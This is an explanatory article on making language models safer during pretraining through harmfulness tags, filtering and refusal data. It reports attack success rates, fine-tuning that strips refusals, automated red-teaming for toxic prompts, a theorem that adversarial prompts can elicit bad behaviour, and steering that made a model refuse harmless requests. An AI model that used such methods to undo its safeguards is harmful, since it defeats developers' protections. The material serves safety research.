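# Conditional Pretraining with Harmfulness Tags and Safety-Curated Training Data

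## What is pretraining, and why try to make a model safe there?

Conditional pretraining is a way of training language models in which developers mark passages of the training text with special tokens that indicate a property of the passage, such as harmfulness. It is one of a few methods that try to make a model safe by changing the text it first learns from. Others remove harmful text, rewrite it, or add examples of an assistant declining harmful requests. Developers more commonly train the model on a broad range of web text and teach it to refuse afterwards. Any advantage of intervening earlier depends on what each stage of training does to a model.

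### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "She put the kettle on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "treaty" almost none. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which the model is trained to make these predictions on a very large body of text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used 600 billion tokens to pretrain a small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

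Training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to it. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often tokens follow one another in the training text.

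The formula ignores what the text is about. It penalizes a wrong guess in a racist tirade as much as one in a bread recipe, so training makes the model better at predicting both. The result is a base model, which is the model after pretraining and before any further training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, that the base version of GPT-4 is good at producing text like its pretraining text but does not readily follow instructions. If a user types the opening lines of a tirade, the most likely continuation is more of the tirade, because that is what follows such lines on the web.

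One measure of a model's safety is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests it complies with. A lower rate is safer. Because a base model does not take instructions, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, reworded harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the model to finish. A base model they had pretrained in the standard way had an ASR of 44%. In most such tests another language model judges which answers are harmful, so studies that use different judges or requests can report different rates for the same model.

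### Post-training, and how refusals wear off

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining to turn it into an assistant. They fine-tune it, continuing its training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, typically dialogues in which an assistant answers well. They may also collect ratings of the model's answers and reinforce the ones people prefer. Developers usually teach refusals at this stage by including harmful requests and training the model to decline them.

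Refusals that enter this late can be lost by accident through benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics, to make the model better at some task. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 256 extra examples of safety training, after which neither complied with any request in a standard harmfulness test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The Llama model's ASR rose from 0% to 85.7%, and the Qwen model's rose to 72.4%. When the models started from about 10,000 safety examples instead of 256, the rates after benign fine-tuning were still 59.6% and 67.5%.

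These numbers are alarming, but they partly reflect the training procedure. The hundred examples that broke the Llama model's refusals also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 14 points, which suggests the training was rather harsh. The Qwen model lost only three points, so harshness can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a popular technique that restricts how training can change the network. With LoRA, the hundred examples raised the ASR to 24.5% on Llama and to just 0.1% on Qwen, though after 5,000 examples the rates were 58.8% and 21.2%. Both models are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest ones are as fragile.

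*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why refusals are so easily undone. One is that pretraining uses far more data than post-training, so a model under further training moves back towards what it learned first. Maini and colleagues make a similar point, writing that "alignment is not unlearning". On their view, post-training covers up habits that the model already formed in pretraining. If so, safe behaviour ought to last longer when the model learns it in pretraining, which is the main reason to start there.

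Guo and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0% after the hundred benign ones. This repair takes little data, but someone has to do it. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, the people who fine-tune it may not know that it needs repair.

### Four things to do with a harmful document

Suppose a web crawl collects a forum post urging readers to harass a colleague. A model in pretraining learns only from the text it has to predict, so the developer can address the post only by changing that text.

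The developer can drop the post by filtering the training data. A classifier scores every document for harm, and the developer removes those above some threshold. The model then gets no practice writing such posts, but it also learns less about what harassment looks like.

The developer can also keep the post and label it. In conditional training, which researchers adapted to language-model pretraining in 2023, a control token such as "bad" goes before the text. Maini and colleagues instead insert a harmfulness tag at scattered points inside the document. With either method, the model still learns what such posts are like, but it associates them with the label. In terms of the formula above, it learns the probability of the text given the label, so the developer can later ask it for harmless text.

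A third option is to have another language model rephrase the post, for example as a classroom discussion of workplace harassment and its effects on people. This keeps the information and removes the incitement.

Finally, a language model can turn the post into a dialogue in which someone asks for help harassing a colleague and the other speaker declines and explains why. These refusals go into the pretraining text with the rest of the data, so the model is trained on refusals long before post-training.

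Developers can combine the four methods, as Maini and colleagues did for SafeLM, the safety-curated model that most of the later experiments build on. Only filtering reduces the model's overall exposure to the subject of harm. Researchers disagree about whether that is a benefit. A model that has seen little harmful text may be less able to produce it, but it may also be less able to recognise a harmful request.

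### Looking inside the model

ASR measures a model's behaviour, but much of the case for labelling concerns the activations that precede that behaviour. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model processes a text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers while leaving the model itself untouched. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score:

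$$\text{score}(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The researcher fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$; σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Sam and colleagues, for example, took web texts that another model had rated as safe or unsafe, ran them through their own models, and trained probes on the activations to tell the two groups apart. If a probe does this accurately, harm is linearly accessible in that model. Researchers use such a simple classifier because it can do little processing itself, so its success has to come mostly from the activations.

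The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful text above a random safe one. An AUC of 0.9 means the harmful text scores higher in nine out of ten such pairs, while random guessing gives 0.5.

Probing does not show whether the model uses the information. Activation steering partly answers this question by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) averaged a chat model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones to get a direction $v$ that represents harmfulness. Adding $v$ to the activations at the most sensitive layer of Llama-3-Instruct-8B made the model refuse 94% of the harmless instructions it was given.

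### Weak supervision and elicitation

Weak supervision means training signals from a source that is less capable or less accurate than one would like, such as a small classifier, or a hurried human rater. One would expect a model that learns from bad labels to end up about as bad as the labels. Burns and colleagues found that it often does better. They had a small model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, label examples for a range of language tasks, errors included, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. To score the outcome they asked how much of the distance between the weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels the student had covered:

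$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions.

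Their explanation is that a strong pretrained model already represents many of the relevant distinctions, so the weak labels only have to indicate which one the trainer wants. Getting a model to act on something it has already learned, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation. If so, concepts that are more salient inside the model should be easier to elicit. One measure of salience that Burns and colleagues tried was linear accessibility, or how well a linear probe can read a concept from the model's activations. A probe trained with correct labels on the base model reached 72% accuracy on a set of tasks, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained with correct labels reached 78%, which suggests that even poor supervision had made the right concept easier to read.

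The theory is less settled than the experiments. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the effect mathematically as the elicitation of latent knowledge, but it assumes that pretraining has already sorted the strong model's neurons by task, which is close to assuming what needs to be explained. In the experiments, the effect was weak when the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, probably the task in the study closest to judging harmlessness. Extra training on unlabelled chatbot conversations before the weak labels arrived raised the share of the gap recovered on this task by about 10 to 20 percentage points. This result is suggestive for safety in pretraining because more exposure to the right kind of text, without any labels, made the later supervision more effective.

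The hope is that the same applies to harm. If pretraining leaves a model with a clear internal distinction between harmful and harmless text, a few imperfect labels might be enough to make it act on that distinction. The behaviour might also survive later fine-tuning, since it would rest on something the model learned early and thoroughly.

### Two claims

That hope contains two claims that need separate tests. The accessibility claim is that labelling or curating harmful text in pretraining makes harm more linearly accessible. A probe's AUC is the natural measure of this. The elicitation claim is that the same methods make harmless behaviour easier to bring out and harder to lose. This has to be tested on the model's behaviour, by measuring how low the ASR goes for a given amount of supervision and how much of the gain is left after benign fine-tuning.

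A model can represent harm clearly and still comply with a harmful request, so good probe results don't guarantee good behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that the chat models they studied encode the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along nearly unrelated directions (in Llama 2 the average cosine similarity was around 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Many harmful requests that the models accepted were still represented internally as harmful. Fine-tuning models to accept such requests eliminated the refusals but hardly changed the internal measure of harmfulness.

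Guo and colleagues found much the same thing after benign fine-tuning. In their damaged Llama model, the signal for refusal still built up through the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal for compliance overtook it near the output. Replacing the damaged model's final-layer activations with those of the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take speech and sound as input also still detect harm after fine-tuning but no longer refuse. If the failure lies between recognising harm and acting on it, a sharper representation of harm may not necessarily prevent it.

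Sam and colleagues varied when tagged, rephrased and refusal data entered pretraining. Probes separated harmful from safe text best when the data were there from the start, but under ordinary sampling the safest base models had first spent 20% or 60% of pretraining on safe text alone. Including the data from the start did give the safest output under SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops candidate continuations when the model is likely to produce a harmfulness tag next.

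## How does a control token change what a model learns?

Control tokens were first used in large language models to choose a style of writing. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) built CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, so that users could ask for a horror story or a product review without having to find the right opening words. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, news archives, 45 Reddit forums and other sources. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a control code for the source at the front of each.

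The rest of the training was ordinary. The model still learned to predict each token from the ones before it, but the code was now always among them:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $c$ is the code. After training, the model continued the same opening differently under different codes. It continued "A knife" as a scene with a scream and a weeping spider under the horror code, and as a remark that the knife does its job well under the reviews code. For some of the web text the code was the page's address, and the model learned fine distinctions between addresses. When Keskar and colleagues changed only the year in an invented news address, from 2007 to 2014 to 2018, the American president in the resulting article changed from Bush to Obama to Trump.

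The codes also work in reverse. Given a sentence, one can compute how probable it is under each code and rank the sources accordingly:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior $p(c)$, because the sources' true shares of the training data favoured the largest ones too heavily. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the highest-ranked source was Reddit's legal advice forum. So such a model contains an estimate of what kind of text it has been given. That estimate is the weak point of ordinary models, which is why a tag is useful for safety.

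### Tagging by quality

CTRL's codes record where a text came from, which is only loosely related to whether anyone would want more text like it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead labelled text by a judgement of whether it was wanted. They ran the experiment once for each of three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that violates the language's official style guide. Each model was small, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

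They first split every document into segments (sentences for ordinary text, lines for code) and scored each segment automatically. For toxicity they used Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They scored sentences rather than whole documents partly because Detoxify was trained on short texts. For personal information they used a detector that counts names, email addresses and the like, and for code they used a standard style checker.

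Next they compared each score with a threshold and put a "good" token before the segments that passed and a "bad" token before the rest. A forum post with three polite sentences and one insult would get three "good" tokens and one "bad" one. The thresholds were strict. In the toxicity experiment, a sentence was tagged "bad" if its estimated probability of toxicity was above about 0.00056, and in the other two experiments a single detected problem was enough. Many of the "bad" sentences were presumably innocuous, so the tag means something closer to "not clearly fine".

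Training then used the ordinary loss on the tagged text. In other words, it maximised

$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots)$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th segment and $c^i$ is its tag. The loss gives bad segments the same weight as good ones. The tags are part of the sequence too, which means that the model also learns to predict them. After a hostile sentence, for example, it learns that a "bad" token is a likely next token.

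Korbak and colleagues began generation with a "good" token. But a model that has learned to predict tags could still produce a "bad" token before its second sentence and then write a sentence to match. For toxicity and personal information, they therefore set the probability of both tokens to zero throughout generation. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted those tokens from the finished program.

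Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences untagged. They measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a far larger model, on text GPT-3 had written. That text contains no tags, and they conjecture that it was therefore unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged sentences. Leaving a few sentences untagged improved the match slightly, with almost no loss of safety. Training on a few untagged sentences may also help when both tokens are blocked, because every sentence after the first then has no tag of its own.

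### An average over kinds of text

The procedure cut the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten compared with standard pretraining. The basic reason it can work is a piece of elementary probability. Suppose text comes in several kinds, such as good and bad. Nobody tells an ordinary model which kind it is about to continue, so its predictions amount to an average over the possibilities:

$$p(x \mid \text{context}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{context})\; p(x \mid c, \text{context})$$

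The first factor is the model's estimate of the probability that the continuation will be of kind $c$, given the text so far. The second is its prediction of what text of that kind would look like. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus made up of Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the estimate for Reddit, and the model starts writing that way. They point out that whoever writes the context therefore controls the estimate, including the user in the case of a chatbot.

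If the developer supplies $c$ as an input, the first factor drops out and only one term of the sum is left:

$$p(x \mid c = \text{good}, \text{context})$$

The context still determines the topic and everything else about the continuation, but in theory it no longer affects whether the continuation is good or bad. Castillo and colleagues apply the same idea with hundreds of labels.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) had earlier used a similar decomposition to argue that ordinary alignment is fragile. It treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, whose weights a prompt can shift. If the two components are distinguishable enough, then for any positive weight on the ill-behaved one, some prompt makes the model behave like it. Training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it would then not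 protect a model from a determined adversary. The theorem depends on these assumptions, and the prompt may be long or hard to find. Still, it shows why one might want to specify the kind of text directly with a control token, and not just make the bad kind unlikely.

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats all of alignment as Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model is a prior that is conditioned on evidence about what people prefer. On this view, fine-tuning and tagging are different ways to do the conditioning, and tagging does it during pretraining.

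### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the averaging can matter. Suppose that 5% of the segments in a corpus are bad, in the sense that they come from hostile writing. Not every sentence in a hostile passage is itself toxic, so let 60% of the bad segments be toxic, along with 0.5% of the good ones. With no particular context, an ordinary model that has learned these proportions produces a toxic segment this often:

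$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.005 \approx 3.5\%$$

Now give the model a context that looks hostile enough to raise $p(\text{bad})$ to one half:

$$0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.005 \approx 30\%$$

The model is the same in both lines, and the context only shifts weight from one term of the average to the other. If the model instead generates after a "good" token, both rates ideally fall to 0.5%, the share of toxic segments among the good ones.

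The formula describes an ideal case, because it treats the tag as a fact about the continuation, whereas the network receives it as one more token in the context. Training has to teach the model to rely on that token even when the rest of the context points the other way. This is probably one reason to tag sentences and not whole documents. A corpus with sentence-level tags contains many places where a good sentence follows a bad one, and these teach the model to follow the tag despite the earlier text. With one tag per document, a hostile opening followed by "good" text would be rare. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. However, their tagged models became more toxic as an adversary kept searching for worse prompts, so the context evidently still had some influence.

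### What happens when the tags are wrong

The example also assumed a perfect classifier. Suppose instead that the classifier mislabels a tenth of the bad segments as good. These make up 0.5% of the corpus, and they join the 95% that are really good. The toxic share of everything tagged "good" is now

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.005}{0.955} \approx 0.8\%$$

The floor has risen from 0.5% to 0.8%, and prompting more strongly for "good" text can't lower it, because the model has correctly learned what "good" means in its training data.

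That looks like a small price, but it is the price without a hostile context. The context in the example raised the odds of bad text from 1 to 19 up to even, so it multiplied them by 19. Among segments tagged "good", the odds that a segment is really bad are 1 to 190. If the same context multiplies these odds by 19 as well, they become 1 to 10, and the model now puts a weight of one in eleven on bad text that the classifier missed:

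$$\tfrac{1}{11} \times 0.60 + \tfrac{10}{11} \times 0.005 \approx 5.9\%$$

This is still far better than 30%, but more than ten times the ideal figure. Because of the errors, the weight on the ill-behaved component is no longer zero, so the writer of the context regains some influence, as one would expect from Wolf and colleagues' argument.

This calculation spreads the classifier's mistakes evenly over the bad text, which is optimistic. A real classifier is more likely to miss some kinds of bad text than others, such as polite contempt without swear words. If it missed all bad text of a certain style, the tag would not help in contexts of that style, because such text was always labeled "good" in the training data.

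The opposite mistake is much less dangerous. If the classifier also tagged a tenth of the good segments as "bad", the floor would barely change. This favours strict thresholds like those of Korbak and colleagues, which accept many false alarms in order to miss little. But "good" then covers a narrower range of writing, and the false alarms may fall unevenly. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* that Perspective API, the commercial toxicity classifier they used, has shown bias against marginalised communities. A model that learned from such tags might treat some people's ordinary way of writing as "bad" and avoid it when asked for "good" text.

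### Writing the label in words

At about the same time as Korbak and colleagues, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA published a study that used labels made of ordinary text. They split their corpus into 2,000-token samples and used Perspective API to score each one between 0 and 1. Samples scoring 0.5 or above counted as toxic, and those below 0.1 as non-toxic. They left the ambiguous samples in between unlabeled.

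"Adding Instructions during Pretraining" compares two kinds of toxicity label, both placed before the training sample. MEDA uses a score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and INST uses a description or an instruction, such as "This is a non-toxic post." At generation time, the user puts the non-toxic version of the label before the prompt.

MEDA labels every toxic sample "toxicity: 0.5", even one that Perspective API rated 0.8, and every non-toxic sample "toxicity: 0.1". Compared with a standard model, these two fixed values reduced by 36% the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. When Prabhumoye and colleagues used the actual scores to two decimal places instead, the reduction was only 7%. Exact scores probably work worse because they give the model a less clear contrast. They divide the same text among dozens of labels, many of them rare, and the difference between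 0.03 and 0.04 is mostly noise.

INST did somewhat better than MEDA, with an average reduction of 61% against 54% over four models. It also labelled more harmless text (31% of the whole corpus, against 17%), but labelling more harmless text did not improve MEDA in a test on the smallest model. INST's wording may have helped, since "non-toxic" has more meaning in the rest of the corpus than "toxicity: 0.1" does.

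Both methods left most of the corpus unlabelled, about 65% of samples for INST and 79% for MEDA. Prabhumoye and colleagues also withheld the label from a tenth of the clearly toxic samples, so that the model would see toxic text both with and without it. The models therefore worked with or without a label in the prompt, but nearly all of the benefit came from using one. With the non-toxic label, the reduction in toxicity was 43 percentage points larger for MEDA and 54 points larger for INST than without it. The mixture formula predicts this, because a model prompted without a label still averages over both kinds of text, even if it has learned to tell them apart.

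Prabhumoye and colleagues note that the toxic version of the label makes the model generate toxic text, and the same is presumably true of a "bad" token. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block that token, but it can't stop people who have downloaded the parameters from using it.

### Using the source as the label

A developer can also label documents by source, as CTRL did, instead of using a classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MeCo, which puts the web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The main aim was to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens with MeCo did as well on ten standard tests as one trained on 240 billion tokens in the usual way.

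For most of the training, MeCo differs from the procedure of Korbak and colleagues in only one technical respect, which is that the loss covers the document but not the label. Gao and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training on the label tokens slightly hurt performance. The difference makes sense given where the labels are. A domain name at the start of a document has no context before it, so the model could learn little from predicting it except how common each website is. A tag in the middle of a document can be predicted from the sentences before it, so learning to predict it gives the model practice at judging where a text is heading.

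MeCo drops the labels for the last 10% of training. Without this step, the model did worse than a standard model when tested without labels, scoring 50.3% on average against 55.7%. Mixing 10% of unlabelled text in throughout training raised the score to 56.4%, and saving it for the end raised it to 56.7%. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged for a similar purpose. A smaller share was enough for them because they always started their models with a "good" token, whereas Gao and colleagues wanted a model that works normally without any label.

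The domain-name labels were useful for safety, although no one had scored the text for harm. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from their models and scored them with Detoxify, as Korbak and colleagues had done. Starting the text with Wikipedia's domain name lowered the average toxicity of the standard model's output, and lowered it considerably further for the MeCo model. Presumably the standard model had also learned some connection between web addresses and the text around them. The label is crude for this purpose because it steers the model toward text that resembles Wikipedia in every way, including style and subject matter, when the user only wants text that isn't toxic.

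Gao and colleagues also tested whether the label needs to mean anything by replacing each domain name with a random string, the same one for every document from that site. The average test score was unchanged at 56.7%, so the benefit to learning evidently comes from marking which documents belong together. Meaning does matter for steering, however. Gao and colleagues improved results on a general knowledge test by prompting with factquizmaster.com, a site that does not exist. This only works if the model can infer from the name what such a site would contain, so an invented random string would not help. A "good" token is like a random string in this respect, because its meaning depends on which documents the classifier labels with it.

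Training with labels can make a model worse at inferring what the label would have told it, and the mixture formula helps to explain why. A model that always receives $c$ gets less practice at working out $p(c \mid \text{context})$ for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on models trained on artificial languages, where the hidden property behind each text was known exactly. It reports that models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties from short prompts without a label, but caught up with models trained in the standard way when prompts were longer. Artificial languages are much simpler than web text, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If it does, a tagged model would be weakest on short harmful requests with no tag, where it would have to recognise the harm from a few words.

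## Did tagged pretraining beat filtering and fine-tuning?

Toxicity tags were first used to train models that had already been pretrained. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) continued training GPT-2 on a random sample of web documents, each with a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token in front. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead tagged text from the start of pretraining, and compared this with filtering, three other ways of using the scores behind the tags, and fine-tuning.

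In the small models tested, tagging gave the best balance between reducing unwanted text and preserving general ability, and it beat every fine-tuning run. These results are not decisive, though. Filtering did better on some measures of code, it left much less text to train on, and the fine-tuning was quite different from what developers use for chat models.

### Five ways to use a score

Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the ideal amount for 124 million parameters according to the scaling research of the time. For toxicity and personal information, the text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection. For code style it came from 1.5 million Python files. One model in each experiment learned from its text in the ordinary way, and the others used the automatic scores in one of five ways:

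- Filtering averages the scores of a document's segments, drops the documents with the worst averages, and repeats the rest until the model has seen 3.32 billion tokens.
- Conditional training keeps all the text and tags each segment "good" or "bad".
- Unlikelihood training treats acceptable segments as usual, but on the others it trains the model to make the actual tokens less probable.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses the ordinary loss and multiplies each segment's share of it by a weight that grows with the segment's score.
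- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) also trains the model to predict the score, and weights each token by how far its segment beat the prediction.

RWR weights each sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the sentence's score and β sets how much the score matters. In the toxicity experiment, $R$ was minus the probability of toxicity and β was 1, so a sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 got a weight of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, compared with 1 for a harmless one. It's not surprising that RWR reduced toxicity only slightly, since the model was still trained substantially on toxic sentences.

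### The trade-off with ability

To measure unwanted output, Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt and scored them with the same tools that had scored the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, about 13 times lower. The scores of the tagged and filtered models kept falling throughout training, so more data might have lowered them further.

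Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so any kind of toxic writing it misses counts as harmless in both. Human readers might see a smaller improvement than Detoxify measured.

For general ability, the main measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)}$$

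Here the $x_i$ are 4,096 short passages written by GPT-3, and π is the small model. If GPT-3 assigns a passage ten times the probability that the small model does, the passage adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the sum. A lower divergence means that the small model's predictions are closer to GPT-3's, so it is probably more capable. The measure favours plain pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way.

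With two measures, there may be no single best method. A method is on the trade-off frontier (or Pareto frontier) if no other method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. For toxicity, conditional training beat the other four methods on both measures. It was also on the frontier for personal information and code style, making it the only method on the frontier in all three experiments. Filtering produced the fewest style violations in code and was best or second-best at reducing unwanted output in every experiment, but it diverged most from GPT-3 on personal information and code.

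Ordinary benchmarks gave a somewhat different picture. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
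| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4. The differences between the top three toxicity models are about as large as the random variation between runs, so neither tagging nor filtering hurt performance much on this test. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the ordinary model beat most of the others. Only filtering closed the gap, and only when a model got 100 attempts at each problem. Filtering therefore seemed to hurt code models when measured by divergence, but to do fairly little harm when measured by working programs. I would give the second measure more weight, since most users want programs that work.

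RWR and AWR may have done poorly on toxicity mostly because of their batch size rather than their losses. Both used 1,024 in that experiment, while the other methods used 64, so they made fewer updates for the same number of tokens. In the personal-information experiment they also used 64, and their GLUE scores were close to those of the other methods.

### A strict tag and a looser filter

Both tagging and filtering need a threshold. Korbak and colleagues tried several for each method and kept the one with the best combination of output score and divergence from GPT-3. In the toxicity experiment, a sentence got a "good" tag if it scored below 0.00056, and a document survived the filter if its average score was below about 0.00078. Despite these similar thresholds, only about the safest 5% of sentences got a "good" tag, while the filter kept the best 25% of documents. The model then trained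 on the filtered documents about four times.

This suggests why tagging did so well. If the filter had been as strict as the tag, the model would have read the same 5% of the text about twenty times. Tagging lets a developer set a very high standard for the output while the model still learns grammar, facts and more from the other 95%. The tagged model did about as well as the ordinary one on GLUE, which is consistent with this.

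This also put filtering at a disadvantage. A developer who filters a web crawl would normally replace the discarded documents with new ones, so the model would not see the same text four times. The filter also averaged over whole documents, so it could let through an insult in an otherwise polite document, whereas sentence tags would catch it. The experiment shows that sentence tagging beat document filtering when text was scarce, but not how much each of the tags, the smaller unit and the extra text contributed.

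In reply to readers' questions, the team said that what the model writes after a "bad" token tends to be toxic, though not always, given the strict threshold. They had not systematically compared the model's abilities in the two modes. One proposed safeguard was to delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the parameters before releasing the model. This would make the "bad" mode harder to trigger, but the model would keep what it learned from the "bad" text.

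### Starting at 0%, 50% or 90%

To compare pretraining with fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues took copies of the ordinary model after 1.66 billion tokens (half of the budget) and after 2.97 billion (90%). They trained these copies for another 1.66 billion and 300 million tokens, respectively, using one of the five methods for each copy. The text and its order were the same as in pretraining, so the main difference was when the scores began to affect training.

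Tagging from the start gave the lowest scores in all three experiments. For personal information, the average score (detected items per character) was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 when fine-tuning began halfway through training, and 0.0023 when it began at 90%. (The paper gives the length of that last run as 3.3 billion tokens, but this is the whole training budget, so the run was presumably 330 million.) Korbak and colleagues call tagging from the start two to three times as effective as fine-tuning from 90%, but these scores differ by a factor of only about 1.8. The gap in toxicity was larger.

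The test favored fine-tuning in one way, because it gave fine-tuning 10% or 50% of the training budget, while the team put the usual share at 0.1% to 1.6%. But fine-tuning also had two disadvantages. The ordinary model had never seen the "good" and "bad" tokens, and adding them made it noticeably less safe and less capable for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, a third of the shorter run. The models that started tagged training earlier also saw more tagged text in total, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more tagged text. Sam and colleagues later varied the starting point in models with 1.7 billion parameters, and the earliest start did not always produce the safest model.

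The more serious limitation is the kind of fine-tuning tested. Post-training usually includes dialogues and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reinforces the answers that people prefer. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did worse than their other fine-tuning methods. Those methods trained the models further on web text and code with scores attached, and none taught a model to refuse requests. The result therefore supports the claim that tagging early is better than tagging late, but gives little evidence about whether tagging is better than post-training as developers practise it.

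The team suggested a general explanation, the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that it is easier to learn good behaviour than to forget bad behaviour. They acknowledged that they had no strong evidence for it, though there is some indirect support because larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of early tagging should grow with model size, which an experiment at a single size can't test. The team also thought that preference training during pretraining was unlikely to be as efficient as RLHF at producing a usable assistant, though it might reduce the amount of RLHF needed. Korbak's thesis similarly presents the method as complementary to RLHF.

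### Prompts chosen by an adversary

Unprompted text is an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also used automated red-teaming, in which another language model searches for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour. For each model, they ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Fine-tuned models were less robust than the tagged model. For personal information, the tagged model's score after ten rounds matched a fine-tuned model's score after one.

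The tagged model had some weak points that the averages don't show. The worst toxicity prompts listed in the paper drew an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, the tagged model did worse, scoring 0.058 against the ordinary model's 0.036. It was safer against most prompts the adversary found, but the single most effective prompt worked better on it, which matters to a developer worried about a determined attacker.

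Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity, where the worst listed prompt had a score of only 0.008, but the least robust on personal information. The model it trained to avoid toxicity also did very badly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The adversary made progress against every method, and the scores were still rising after the tenth round.

### Up to 8.3 billion parameters

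Since these models were about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, readers asked whether the results would hold at a larger scale. The team were not sure, but they thought the steady improvement with more data was weak evidence that bigger models would benefit too.

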